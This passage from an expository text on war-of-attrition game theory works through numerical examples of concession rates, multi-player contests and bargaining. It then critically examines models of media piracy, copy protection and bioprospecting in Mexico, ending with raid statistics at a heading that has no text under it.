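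Only income that a side would lose by leaving should count towards r. A firm that also earns 6 a month in another town keeps that income whether it wins, loses or goes on fighting, so its incentives don't change.

The calculation also works best when income is steady. Georgiadis and colleagues found that the equilibrium with random concessions disappears if income during the contest varies randomly and the two sides would get different amounts by leaving, however small the variation and the difference are. A firm with volatile sales may therefore not behave as the simple formula predicts, even if its average income is known.

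### When waiting is profitable but being last is costly

Rivals that profit from waiting may still have to stop eventually. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) models two players who both earn income while they wait. If one moves, the other may earn more but incurs a penalty for being last.

The main example is two shops that sell the same product from stock they bought before its wholesale price rose. Both must eventually raise their prices. While both keep the old price, they split the customers. When one raises its price, all the customers go to the other, which earns more but may run out of stock and disappoint customers. The stock makes waiting profitable but limits how long a shop can wait, because every sale uses some of it.

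Suppose each shop earns 10 a day while both wait, and 20 a day if the other has already raised its price. Being last costs 50, and once both have raised their prices, competition leaves them no profit. On any day, a shop that keeps the old price gains the day's income but risks the penalty if its rival moves that day. Let F be the probability that the rival has already moved and f the probability per day that it moves now. At equilibrium the gain and the expected penalty are equal:

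10(1 − F) + 20F = 50f.

Under this rule, the probability F rises from 0 to 1 in about 3.5 days. If the shops have enough stock to wait up to 10 days, both keep the old price for the first 6.5 days and then raise it at a random time in the last 3.5. With a penalty of 100 instead of 50, they would start raising prices after about 3 days.

In an ordinary war of attrition, a contestant stays because its rival may soon leave. Here, a contestant has a reason to move first if its rival may soon move. Outlasting the rival also brings only extra income for a while, not a prize.

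The result depends on each shop picking its date in advance and sticking to it. Once the rival has moved, the penalty is already due and the remaining shop's income has doubled, so a shop that could change its plans for free might stay longer. Stańczak and Struski argue that changing plans is often expensive, for instance when a factory has booked a maintenance crew. They apply the same model to maintenance, where a firm that keeps its machines running while its competitor's are shut down gets more business but wears its machines out faster. Christian Seel had already used the model's name in 2016 for a different game.

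### Room for several, but not for all

Some resources can support several contestants but not everyone who wants a share. Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, studies contests for several equal prizes in which each player can win at most one and the players know each other's costs and values.

If only one player has to leave, any departure ends the contest. Each player therefore compares its own cost with the combined concession rate of all its rivals. With N players, the equilibrium rate for player i is

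λᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ cₙ/Vₙ − cᵢ/Vᵢ,

where the sum is over all players. With two players, this reduces to the rates found earlier for unequal contestants.

In Wang's example, a market has shrunk and can now support two firms but not three. Each firm earns 36 per period before fixed costs while all three stay, and would earn 64 if one left.

| Fixed cost | Loss per period with three firms | Profit per period with two firms | Chance of being the one that leaves |
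|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 3 | 25 | 52% |
| 40 | 4 | 24 | 34% |
| 41 | 5 | 23 | 14% |

This contest has several prizes, and firms earn income during the fight, with sales covering most of each firm's fixed costs. Again, the firm with the lowest costs is the most likely to leave. Consumers benefit from the fight, since three firms sell more at a lower price than two. But the total benefit to firms and consumers rises from 150 per period during the fight to between 175 and 177 after it, depending on which firm leaves. The best result would be for the least efficient firm to leave at once.

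An equilibrium of this kind doesn't always exist when there are more than two players. If the fixed costs were 61, 62 and 63, the firms would lose 25, 26 and 27 per period while all three stayed, and would make profits of only 3, 2 or 1 if they won. To keep the weakest firm in the contest, the other two would have to concede at a combined rate of 27 per period. But the formula then gives the weakest firm a negative concession rate, which is impossible. Equilibria in which one firm leaves immediately still exist.

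Now suppose that five bear families arrive at a carcass that can feed only two. Three must leave, and Wang shows that there are equilibria in which two leave immediately and the other three then fight over the two places. In that fight, at least one family expects to gain nothing. If it had already lost anything by waiting for the first two to leave, it would end up with a loss overall, so the first two must leave at the start. They aren't necessarily the weakest, and when all five families are about equally strong, they could be any two.

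The result is sharper when each contestant knows only its own value for the prize. Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, found that the contestants with the lowest values then leave immediately, until only one more contestant remains than there are prizes. Wang explains why. If one more departure would end the contest, a contestant that plans to leave very soon has a chance of winning roughly proportional to the short time it has left, and so is its cost of waiting. If two more departures are needed, the chance that both happen in time is proportional to the square of that time, which is far smaller, so the contestant should leave now. The same argument then applies to a contestant that plans to leave slightly later, and so on.

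Contestants can sort themselves by value instantly even though nobody can see anyone else's value. Levin explains this by first assuming that a contestant that leaves keeps paying some fraction of the cost until the contest ends. In his example, three people compete for one prize, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those who leave pay half the cost. On average, the first departure takes 0.04 units of time and the second takes another 0.25. As the fraction shrinks towards zero, so does the time before the first departure, so sorting is instant in the limit, but the second stage still lasts 0.25.

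If those who leave keep losing as much as those who stay, the early departures are no longer quick. Klemperer and Bulow apply this case to firms that support competing technical standards. All of the firms lose money until the industry settles on a standard, including those that have abandoned their own. A firm with no hope of winning saves money by giving up only if this ends the contest sooner. When each firm gives up then doesn't depend on how many others still have to give up or on what they do.

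A prize can also be divided into unequal shares, with larger shares going to those who stay longer. *The N-Player War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (Helgesson and Wennberg, 2018) builds on a model of this kind by Haigh and Cannings. Suppose three equally strong animals compete for shares of 0, 4 and 10, given out in the order in which they leave, and each loses 1 for every minute it waits. Any animal can get the smallest share, 0, by leaving at once, and at equilibrium its average gain after subtracting its waiting losses is also 0. On average, the three animals' combined losses therefore equal the 14 they are competing for.

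If the shares were 2, 5 and 7, the total would still be 14, but each animal would expect to get 2 and together they would waste only 8. If the shares were equal, no animal would gain by waiting. The waste therefore depends on how unequal the shares are as well as on their total.

### Why rivals don't simply split the prize

Two equally matched rivals on average gain nothing from a war of attrition over a prize of 100. Almost any division of the prize, even 90 to 10, would leave both better off, so if the prize can be divided, we need to explain why they would fight.

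One reason rivals may fight over a prize they could divide is that they may not be able to hold each other to an agreement. Gieczewski gives the example of an army besieging a city. The city can throw some of its wealth over the walls as tribute, but the army can take it and continue the siege. Tribute ends the siege only if too little remains in the city to be worth staying for. Similarly, a protest movement without central leadership may be unable to promise that its members will go home if the government meets half of their demands.

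Two sides can sometimes keep to a division without promises or trust, but only if neither would gain by attacking again. McAfee (2000), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, models two sides that fight over a boundary and choose how much effort to put in at each point. In one kind of equilibrium, they fight until one side has everything. In another, they stop fighting and each keeps part of the territory.

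Rivals may also fight because each is unsure how strong the other is. Neither can rely on the other's claim to need 60, because a side that would accept 30 could say the same, just as an animal could exaggerate how long it will stay. Offering a compromise early can also make a side look weak.

Finally, the whole prize may be worth more than its parts combined. In Wang's market, a single firm would earn 144 before fixed costs, and two firms would earn 64 each, or 128 in total. After fixed costs of 40 per firm, one firm alone would make a profit of 104, but two would make only 48 between them. Sharing the market would waste more than half of the possible profit. Similarly, half a territory could be too small for a pair of birds to raise their young.

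But this alone doesn't explain why the firms fight. They could toss a coin for the market, which would give each an average profit of 52 instead of 24. Or one could pay the other to leave, although competition law often forbids this. If they fight anyway, either they can't make or enforce such a deal, or one of them believes it is strong enough to do better by fighting. When the whole is worth more than its parts, a simple split is less attractive, but there is usually still some arrangement both would prefer to a long contest.

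### Giving up part of the prize

Even without an agreement, one side can give up part of the prize and keep fighting for the rest. Gieczewski adds this option to his model of contests in which both sides can see costs change. For example, a polluting firm facing a boycott might meet some of the activists' demands, hoping the boycott will fade.

He found that such a concession helps only if it reduces the rival's reason to fight by more than it reduces one's own. This is impossible if the prize is a pot of money. Suppose two sides fight over 10, and one has slightly higher costs. When conditions change very slowly, that side loses at once. If it gives up 2, both sides fight over the remaining 8, and its costs are still higher than its rival's. It therefore still loses, and gains nothing by giving up the 2 early.

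Now suppose the prize is a piece of land with a port and a forest, and the sides have equal costs but value the two parts differently.

| | Port | Forest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to side A | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Value to side B | 4 | 7 | 11 |

If they fight over both parts and conditions change very slowly, B has slightly more to gain, so A leaves at once and gets nothing. But A can first give up the forest, which it values at 1. The fight is then only over the port, which is worth 9 to A and 4 to B, so B leaves. A gets 9 instead of nothing, and B gets 7 instead of 11. B can't prevent this by refusing the forest.

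In ordinary bargaining, the other side will refuse an offer worth less than what it expects to get from fighting. A unilateral concession, by contrast, can leave the other side worse off than if no concession had been possible. But the side that receives the concession can keep fighting, so the conceding side may have to give up more than it would in a negotiation, or may find that no concession is worth making.

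In the siege, both sides may value the city's wealth equally, while only the city values the lives of its people. Gieczewski shows that the city should then either pay no tribute or pay just enough to make the army leave at once. A smaller tribute would only give away wealth. The city could get a similar result by destroying some of its wealth, which also leaves the army less to fight for, but then nobody benefits from that wealth.

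If both sides can make concessions and value the parts very differently, they may divide the prize immediately, each taking the part it values more. This happens when conditions don't strongly favour either side. If conditions strongly favour one side, the weaker side gives up the part it values less, and both sides then fight over the other part.

When the values differ only moderately, the result depends on the order of events. If conditions turn first against A, which gives up the forest, and then against B, which gives up the port, they end up sharing the land. If conditions had turned against B from the start, B could have given up the port and then the forest, and A would have won everything.

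These results assume that each side knows the other's values and current costs. A concession therefore reveals nothing new, so it can't make the side that offers it look weak. If rivals are unsure of each other's strength, a small concession could encourage the other side to hold out for more. Gieczewski's model therefore fits a contest whose progress both sides can see, such as a public boycott, better than one that depends on bluffing.

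### Bargaining over incompatible shares

Rivals can also agree to divide the prize but disagree about the shares. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, show that this disagreement can become a war of attrition, even if both sides can propose a compromise at any time.

In one bargaining model, two people divide a total of 1. Each may be obstinate, always demanding the same share and rejecting anything less. An ordinary person can pretend to be obstinate. If both demand 0.6, the first to concede gets the remaining 0.4 and the other gets 0.6, so the prize for outlasting the other person is only 0.2.

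Neither pays anything to wait, but delay makes the money worth less. With a discount rate of 0.1 a year, putting off a payment of 0.4 costs 0.04 a year. To make waiting worthwhile, the other person must concede at a rate of 0.04/0.2, or 0.2 a year. In general, if the demands are a₁ and a₂ and the discount rates are r₁ and r₂, the first person concedes at a rate of

r₂(1 − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

The numerator is the second person's loss from delay, and the denominator is the amount by which the two demands together exceed the total. The table shows what happens when both people make the same demand, with a discount rate of 0.1 and a tiny chance that either is obstinate.

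| Share each demands | Amount in dispute | Concession rate per year | Average delay (years) | Value lost through delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 2.45 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.0125 | 40 | 0.80 |

When both sides demand the same share, an ordinary contestant expects to get only what they would have got by conceding at once. If both demand 0.6 of the prize, each expects 0.4, and delay destroys the other 0.2. The contestants waste only the part that both claim, whereas in the original war of attrition they waste the whole value of the prize.

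Neither person offers to split the money equally, because an obstinate person would never do this and the offer would show that whoever made it is ordinary. The other person, who may still be obstinate, would then have a strong reason to hold out. Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers frequently, a person who has revealed that they are ordinary in this way gives in almost immediately. Each person therefore chooses between holding out and accepting the other's demand, and the details of who makes offers and when don't matter.

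A more modest demand makes a person stronger in this contest. Suppose one person demands 0.6 and the other 0.55, and each has a 1% chance of being obstinate. The person who demanded 0.6 can get 0.45 by conceding, while the other can get only 0.4, so the greedier person loses more from delay. By Abreu and Gul's formula, the greedier person concedes at once 40% of the time. If each had only a 0.01% chance of being obstinate, this would rise to 64%.

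People who can choose their demands therefore have a reason to ask for slightly less than their rival. Abreu and Gul show that if obstinate people might hold out for any of many different demands, delay disappears as such people become very rare. The shares are then inversely proportional to the discount rates. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the more patient person gets 2/3 and the other gets 1/3.

The model therefore predicts long disputes only if obstinacy is reasonably common or people have few demands to choose from. Abreu and Gul think the chance of obstinacy is often large enough to matter, but it is hard to measure. They also admit that their theory shares a weakness they criticise in earlier bargaining theory. A slight chance of irrationality settles the whole outcome, as slight impatience between offers does in the earlier theory.

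Levin adds other costs of a dispute, such as legal fees, directly to the cost of delay. If each person who demands 0.6 also pays a lawyer 0.02 a year, the concession rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the average delay falls from 2.5 years to about 1.7. The two people still lose 0.2 between them, despite the shorter dispute.

Income during the dispute has the opposite effect. Suppose there are no legal fees, and each person earns 0.03 a year from the disputed resource until they settle. The net cost of waiting is then 0.01 a year, the concession rate is 0.05, and the average delay is 10 years. If each earned 0.04 a year, waiting would cost nothing, and neither would have a reason to concede.

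## A war-of-attrition model of piracy and patents on traditional knowledge

In southeast Mexico, media companies accuse local people of piracy for selling copied music and films, and local communities accuse foreign companies of piracy for taking their knowledge of medicinal plants. Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina model both disputes with the game of the whale carcass, in which each of two bear families either fights or leaves.

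### Bears, record companies and pirates

In the piracy version, the media industry and the pirates replace the two families, and the demand for music and films, Q, replaces the carcass. Fighting means trying to keep the other side out of the market, which costs the pirates D₁ and the industry D₂. As before, if both fight, each gets Q/2 minus its own cost. A side that doesn't fight gets nothing.

The names of the actions come from Jean Tirole's textbook on industrial economics, which describes three ways that established firms respond to possible newcomers. Entry is "blockaded" if the firms can carry on as usual because the market doesn't attract newcomers. The firms "deter" entry if they change their behaviour to keep newcomers out, and "accommodate" it if letting them in is more profitable. Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina combine the first two into one action that replaces fighting, and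 they replace leaving with accommodation.

Fitting firms' responses to newcomers into the game causes two problems. Blockading costs an established firm nothing by definition, so only deterrence can have a cost. More seriously, the game gives a firm that accommodates newcomers a payoff of zero, as if it had left the market. In practice such a firm keeps a share of the market, as when a record company stops pursuing pirates but continues to sell records.

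Suppose Q is 100 and the industry would keep sales of 30 if it accommodated the pirates. Against pirates who fight, it gets 50 − D₂ by fighting, so fighting is better than accommodating only if D₂ is below 20. In the original table, the threshold was 50. If the industry kept half the market by accommodating, fighting would never be better in a single period, because it would get 50 − D₂ by fighting and 50 by accommodating. Its only reason to fight would be to have the market to itself later.

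Other economists treat accommodation as a serious option. Hoffmann and Schmidt (2007), in *Piracy of Digital Products*, describe a model by Paul Belleflamme in which copies are worse than originals. Unless the copies are too poor to be a threat, the producer either cuts its price enough to deter copying or accepts some copying and earns a higher margin from fewer customers. Singh (2000), in *Managing Intellectual Property Rights*, argues that owners should maximise the value of their rights, which doesn't always mean enforcing them strictly. An owner can also license its work and take a share of someone else's sales, an option the game doesn't include.

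### What the two sides compete for

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, as when a bear eats whale meat. A song is non-rival, since any number of people can play copies of it without using it up. The industry and the pirates are therefore competing for people who will pay rather than for the song itself.

Owners of non-rival goods can charge for them only if they can refuse access to people who don't pay. Both copyright law and copy protection help them do this. In *La biblioteca de Babel*, Reygadas (2014) says that e-book formats that prevent copying or work only on a particular device create a false scarcity that allows higher prices.

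A carcass holds the same amount of meat whoever eats it, but the total amount people pay for a film depends on who sells it and at what price. Suppose 100 people in a town would pay up to 10 for a film, and another 500 would pay up to 1. A company without competitors earns the most by charging 10.

| What happens | Company's revenue | Pirates' revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pirates | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
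| Pirates charge 1, and 40 of the company's customers switch | 600 | 540 | 1,140 |
| Pirates charge 1, and all 100 switch | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| The company also charges 1, and the two sides split the customers | 300 | 300 | 600 |

In the second row the pirates earn 540 but the company loses only 400, because most of the pirates' customers would never have bought the original. Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina say that in many developing countries piracy is often the only way to get music, films, books and software, so a large share of real pirate sales may be to such customers. In the last row a price war has reduced the total and each side gets 300, whereas the game's formula would give each Q/2, or 500, before the costs of fighting.

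Winning is also worth less to a pirate than to the company. Copyright gives the company a monopoly if the pirates leave, but a pirate who outlasts the company has no right to keep other pirates out and soon has no new films to copy. So the pirates' prize can't be the whole of Q, and unlike the bears, they may well prefer their rival to stay.

### How many producers the market can hold

Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina next treat digital production, legal or pirate, as a business that anyone can enter. Q now stands for the number of copies people buy and p for their price, so total revenue is pQ. Each of n producers gets an equal share, and pays c for production and D for blocking or deterring others. Its profit is

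pQ/n − c − D.

New producers enter as long as this is positive. Entry stops when it reaches zero, at

n = pQ/(D + c).

The published formula lacks the brackets, so read literally, it would divide revenue by D and then add the production cost, c, to the number of producers. With the brackets, if total revenue is 1,000,000, c is 10,000 and D is 40,000, the market holds 20 producers, and if D rises to 90,000, it holds 10.

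But the producers gain nothing from having fewer competitors. With 20 producers, they spend 800,000 on deterrence and 200,000 on production; with 10, they spend 900,000 and 100,000. In both cases, costs use up all the revenue, much as in the random equilibrium of the war of attrition.

The formula also holds only if every producer has the same costs. Suppose that hiding from the police costs each pirate 20,000, while lawyers and copy protection cost each legal firm 60,000. Pirates keep entering until each producer's revenue falls to 30,000, with about 33 producers in the market. A legal firm would then lose 40,000, so the legal firms leave and the pirates stay. Deterrence reduces piracy only if it costs the pirates enough, and a high cost to legal firms makes it less effective.

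Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina call production cost unimportant because it has been falling since the invention of magnetic tape, but they also say that piracy spread because the MP3 format made production cheap. Both claims can hold under the formula, depending on D. If D is 40,000, cutting production cost, c, from 10,000 to 1,000 raises the number of producers only from 20 to 24. If D is zero, the same cut raises it from 100 to 1,000. Cheaper production therefore matters most where nobody makes copying costly in other ways.

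### Does it matter when the pirates leave?

A third version of the model adds time. The industry and the pirates share the market until a date T, when the pirates leave and the industry gains a permanent monopoly. Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina conclude that it doesn't matter how far off T is, as long as copyright gives the industry endless monopoly profits afterwards. This is correct if a payment in a hundred years counts as much as one today, because an endless stream of profits then outweighs any finite loss.

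Firms normally discount later payments, so suppose each payment is worth 0.9 times as much as the same payment one period earlier. Suppose also that total revenue is 100 per period, fighting costs the industry 50 per period, and accommodating the pirates would leave the industry with half the market.

- Accommodating earns 50 per period for ever, which is worth 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 today.
- Fighting earns 50 − 50 = 0 per period until the pirates leave, and 100 per period after that. This is worth 1,000 × 0.9ᵀ today.

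Fighting is worth 531 if the pirates leave after six periods, but only 478 if they leave after seven. Fighting is therefore worthwhile only if they leave within six periods. This limit depends on both the cost of fighting and the discount factor.

| Cost of fighting per period | Longest fight that pays, discount factor 0.9 | Longest fight that pays, discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 periods | 24 periods |
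| 50 | 6 periods | 13 periods |
| 100 | 3 periods | 7 periods |

Even these figures overstate what the industry gains by fighting. Most films and songs lose their audience long before their copyright expires. If revenue falls by a fifth each period while the cost of fighting stays at 50, fighting pays only if the pirates leave after one period. The industry may also lose its monopoly again after the pirates leave. Suppose demand is steady, but each period after they leave there is a 20% chance that new pirates arrive, and the industry then shares the market for good. In that case, a fight of more than two periods no longer pays.

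New pirates are hard to rule out in this model, because its second version assumes that producers enter whenever they can make a profit. A monopoly earning 100 per period should attract them, unless winning the war of attrition has somehow made entry more expensive.

The model also takes T as given, although a war of attrition is meant to explain when a contestant leaves. If the industry doesn't know T, it has to judge how likely the pirates are to leave in the next period. Fighting for one more period costs it the 50 it would have earned by sharing. If the pirates leave, it gains a monopoly worth 1,000 instead of a shared market worth 500, and that gain of 500 is worth 450 after one period's discount. It should therefore keep fighting only if the pirates have at least a 1 in 9 chance of leaving each period. Pirates who make a profit while they share the market have no reason to leave.

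Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina ran a simple simulation of the industry's profits in which the number of producers falls steadily and the cost of deterrence rises steadily. They found that the industry would lose money before it had a monopoly, and that the losses could be so large that firms would rather accommodate. This contradicts their claim that T doesn't matter.

A small example gives the same pattern. Suppose revenue is 100 per period, the number of producers falls by one per period from 10 to 1, and the industry's deterrence cost starts at 5 and rises by 5 per period. The industry makes 5 in the first period, loses 10 in each of the sixth and seventh, and makes 50 in the tenth, when it is alone. If the cost kept rising at that rate, even the monopoly would stop making a profit by the twentieth period. The steady fall in the number of pirates is an assumption both here and in the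 published simulation, so neither is evidence that deterrence drives pirates out.

### A contest over copy protection

Hoffmann and Schmidt use a different kind of contest, in which nobody waits. A single seller first decides how much to supply and how much to spend on copy protection. Consumers then decide how much effort to put into cracking it. If the seller spends Z and the consumers together spend A, the protection fails with probability

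θA/(θA + Z),

where θ measures how effective cracking is compared with protection. If it fails, everyone can download the product free and the seller earns nothing from it. If it holds, everyone pays the seller's price.

The contest is closer to an all-pay auction than to a war of attrition, except that spending more makes winning likelier without guaranteeing it.

The seller can also reduce the effort consumers put into cracking by supplying more at a lower price, since they then have less to gain from a free copy. Below a certain value of θ, the seller does best to combine a lower price with enough protection to stop consumers from trying at all. Above that value, complete deterrence is too expensive, so the seller spends less on protection and accepts the risk of losing the contest.

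The table follows from Hoffmann and Schmidt's formulas. The price is a percentage of the price charged by a seller whose product nobody can crack, and the spending and the profit are percentages of that seller's profit. The last column is the sum of the seller's profit and the consumers' gains in a market with five consumers, as a percentage of the same sum when cracking is impossible.

| How effective cracking is | Price | Spending on protection | Chance that protection holds | Seller's expected profit | Total gain |
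|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| At the threshold | 66 | 47 | 100% | 47 | 93 |
| Twice the threshold | 66 | 23 | 50% | 23 | 121 |
| Four times the threshold | 66 | 12 | 25% | 12 | 138 |

At the threshold there is no piracy, but the threat of it has already cut the seller's profit by more than half. Consumers gain from the lower price, but not enough to make up for the money spent on protection. As cracking becomes more effective, less money goes into protection and more people get the product free, so the total gain rises. This total excludes the cost of creating the product. If low profits discourage companies from making new films, consumers could lose more than they gain.

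A large market is easier for the seller to defend than a small one. One successful crack serves every consumer, so each would like others to do the work. For a given gain per person, the consumers' total effort doesn't grow with their number, but the seller's revenue does. The threshold value of θ is n/(2 + √2), where n is the number of consumers, so it doubles when the market doubles in size.

This model treats accommodation more realistically than the 2015 one, because a seller that stops short of full deterrence still expects to earn something. But its pirates are consumers who copy for themselves, while those in Mexico mostly sold discs and competed for revenue. It also does not cover how long a dispute lasts. Hoffmann and Schmidt add that their results depend on the form of the demand curve, the probability formula and the seller moving first.

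### Healers and a drug company

Bioprospecting is the search for natural compounds that could become drugs. Companies have good reason to start with plants that healers already use. Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina cite an estimate that consulting indigenous people raises the success rate in trials from 1 sample in 10,000 to 1 in 2. They also cite less dramatic figures. In Samoa, 86% of the plants used by healers had significant biological activity, and in Belize, plants from a healer gave four times as many positive results in a first laboratory test against HIV as plants collected at random. A positive laboratory result does not mean that a plant will yield a medicine, so the 1-in-2 estimate probably overstates the value of the knowledge.

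In the model, a group of healers uses knowledge in the public domain, meaning that nobody has exclusive rights to it. A company chooses whether to invest in synthesising the active substance and patenting it, which would give it a monopoly. The healers can either try to block the company or accommodate it.

The caption of the model's payoff table gives "patent and accommodate" as the dominant strategy, but in the text the dominant strategies are to patent and to blockade, if a condition involving the company's cost of entry is met. In practice, according to the text, healers often block and companies don't patent, because the cost of entry is too high.

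A numerical example helps show when each of these could be right. Suppose an uncontested patent would earn the company 100, minus an investment of 30, and the healers value their own use of the knowledge at 20. Resisting costs the healers 5 and adds f to the company's costs. If f is below 70, the company does better by patenting whether or not the healers resist, so patenting is its dominant strategy.

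The healers' best reply then depends on whether resisting protects their own use of the remedy. If the patent takes away the whole 20 whether or not they resist, resisting leaves them with −5 and accommodating leaves them with 0, so they should accommodate, as in the caption. If resisting lets them keep using the remedy, it leaves them with 15, so they should resist, as in the text.

Now suppose f is 90. The company would lose 20 by patenting against resistance, so it stays out if it expects the healers to resist. But staying out isn't a dominant strategy, because a patent would earn 70 if the healers gave way. Resisting isn't dominant for the healers either, because they would waste 5 if no company wanted a patent. To keep the company out, they have to convince it before it invests that they will resist. It can then be worth spending 5 on resistance, even though it couldn't protect their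 use of the remedy once the patent was granted, because the threat stops the company from applying.

A large group of healers may find it difficult to convince the company to stay away. All of them benefit if it does, but only those who organise the resistance do the work, so each would prefer to leave it to others. Hoffmann and Schmidt's consumers face the same problem when they crack copy protection. The 2015 model leaves this problem out because it treats the healers as one player.

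Medical knowledge is non-rival too. A company that makes pills from a compound doesn't use up what the healers know, and a patent on the synthesised substance need not prevent them from preparing the plant as before. The healers lose the 20 only if the patent stops their own use or the pills take away their patients. Otherwise the dispute is about consent and who shares in the profits. A settlement could address both, but the model doesn't include settlement as an action.

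The bioprospecting game also reverses the roles of owner and challenger. In the piracy game, the company holds the copyright and the pirates are the challengers. Here the healers had the knowledge first, and the company is the challenger until it gets its patent. The law then treats the company as the owner, and others who make the patented product become challengers. *There's No Such Thing as Biopiracy* (2006) retells the story of the neem tree this way. An American company uses local knowledge of the plant to develop a pesticide that is more stable than the ones farmers already make. It patents the pesticide, pays the source country nothing and asserts its rights. Ownership can't settle the dispute, because someone who thinks the first users own the knowledge will call the company a pirate, while someone who thinks the improved product deserves a patent will call it an inventor.

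### Free intellectual property zones

Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina propose "free intellectual property zones" to end such disputes. Inside a zone, firms could copy and share material already in the public domain in practice, and use it to develop new products. Owners could still enforce their rights elsewhere. Small and medium-sized firms could make drugs from local plants on the same terms, as long as they manufactured them in the zone. Partnerships between government and business would provide infrastructure and research, and venture capital would support new firms.

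One argument for the zones is that few people had legal access to digital goods. In a 2009 survey, only 18% of Mexican households had an internet connection, and 21% had no telephone, mobile phone, cable television or internet. Mexican copyright law already allowed the government to license the publication or translation of works needed for science, culture and education, with payment to the owner, but Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina say nobody had ever used this provision. They also hope firms working close together would share technology, information and suppliers.

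In their game, a zone would set the cost of fighting to zero for both sides within its borders, so each side would keep half of the prize without wasting anything on the contest. But under their free-entry formula, this gain would disappear. With revenue of 1,000,000, production costs of 10,000 each and no deterrence, 100 producers would enter and spend all the revenue on production. Any benefit to them or their customers would have to come from lower prices or new products, which the model does not include.

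The border is the weak point. Guards can check the shoes leaving a manufacturing zone, but a film copied legally inside this zone can be outside it seconds later. Owners would then spend what they had saved inside the zone on guarding its border. If they guarded it well, firms in the zone would have trouble selling their products elsewhere, and few drug inventors could earn enough from sales in one small district.

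The zones might also hurt the people whose knowledge prompted the proposal. Much traditional medicine is public domain in practice, so any firm in a zone could copy it for free. Healers would be safe from a local monopoly, but they would have no claim to a share of the profits. A study for WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes systems in which access to genetic resources comes with benefit-sharing. These systems recognise the contributions and rights of people who preserved plants and animals or learned how to use them. Sharing benefits settles the dispute, which free copying does not do because it only takes away one side's means of fighting.

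Free access also needs rules, a point Reygadas takes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had long managed shared resources successfully. These communities had clear boundaries and gave most users a say in changing the rules. Their members monitored one another and punished offences in proportion to their seriousness. A zone would at least have a clear boundary. But Ostrom's communities were small and stable, with members who cared about their reputations, and Reygadas doubts that their methods would easily work for knowledge that anyone in the world can use. A zone open to any firm that moved in would face the same difficulty, and the proposal doesn't specify who would make or enforce its rules.

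It is also unclear whether Mexico could create such a zone by itself. As a member of the World Trade Organization, it has to follow the TRIPS agreement, which sets minimum standards of copyright and patent protection. Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina describe Mexico's commitments under the agreement but don't explain how a zone could comply with them. *Las zonas económicas especiales en México* (2020) traces how the government planned more conventional special economic zones, meant to attract investment and jobs, and then cancelled them. Mexican law has since moved further from the proposal. According to Sánchez Escárcega, Vázquez Labra and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Intellectual Property in Mexico*, the country's rules on industrial property are coming closer to international standards, and in April 2026 the government published further amendments on protection and enforcement.

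## What enforcement against copying and resistance to patenting achieved

Police who raid pirates and record companies that sue them try to make staying in the contest too expensive, and healers who resist a patent try to do the same to a drug company. If no new pirates can enter, each one that leaves brings the industry closer to having the market to itself. But if anyone can enter, as the free-entry formula assumes, pirates can leave one after another while the amount of copying stays the same. So we need to know both whether challengers left and whether others replaced them.

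### Raids in Mexico

Between 2007 and 2010, Mexico's federal prosecutors carried out 7,242 raids, arrested 2,508 people and dismantled 714 copying laboratories, according to the official figures that Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina report. That is about one arrest for every three raids and one laboratory for every ten. They give the number of seized copies as "353, 432, 865 million", which can't be right. If "million" is a slip, the total is about 353 million copies, or roughly 49,000 per raid and three for every person in Mexico.

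The number of raids is also hard to reconcile with other counts. Aguiar (2010), in *La piratería como conflicto. Discursos sobre la propiedad intelectual en México*, compares the prosecutors' figures with those of the International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), which lobbies for US copyright industries. The IIPA counted 3,170 raids in 2008, while the prosecutors' total for 2007 to 2010 averages about 1,800 a year. Aguiar also reports more than 6,000 police operations a year late in Vicente Fox's presidency, which ended in 2006. Either raids fell by more than two thirds soon afterwards, or the sources counted different things, such as street sweeps in one case and searches of buildings in another.

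Both sources had a stake in their figures. Prosecutors wanted to show success, and the IIPA wanted the US government to see a serious problem and put pressure on Mexico.

The number of goods seized is an even worse guide to the amount of piracy. According to El Universal, prosecutors confiscated 267,754 counterfeit books in 2007, none in 2008 and fewer than 17,000 in 2009 and 2010 combined. Book piracy is unlikely to have stopped in 2008. *Piratería en México* (Vélez Salas, Vélez Salas and colleagues, 2020) treats the seizure data as unrepresentative and relies on interviews and focus groups instead.

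The IIPA's own estimates, which Aguiar reproduces, give no sign that raids reduced copying.

| Year | Raids | Pirate share of the music market | Pirate share of the film market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 343 | 54% | 55% |
| 2000 | 1,284 | 63% | 40% |
| 2004 | 2,487 | 60% | 70% |
| 2006 | 3,520 | 67% | – |
| 2008 | 3,170 | 80% | – |

The number of raids rose ninefold, while the pirates' share of the music market rose from 54% to 80%. The raids may still have slowed the growth of piracy, and police may have carried out more of them because piracy was growing. The pirates' share also rises when legal sales fall, even if pirates sell no more than before. Legal music sales in Mexico fell from $665 million to $360 million in the four years to 2004. The industry blamed pirates for this fall, but people were also starting to get music in other ways.

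Chávez-Angeles and Sánchez-Medina accept that nobody can evaluate the raids properly, because the total amount of piracy is unknown. They think new laboratories probably replaced the ones that police dismantled, since copying equipment was cheap. If so, the raids raised the pirates' costs, as the model requires, but didn't bring the industry any closer to a monopoly.

### When the raids stopped

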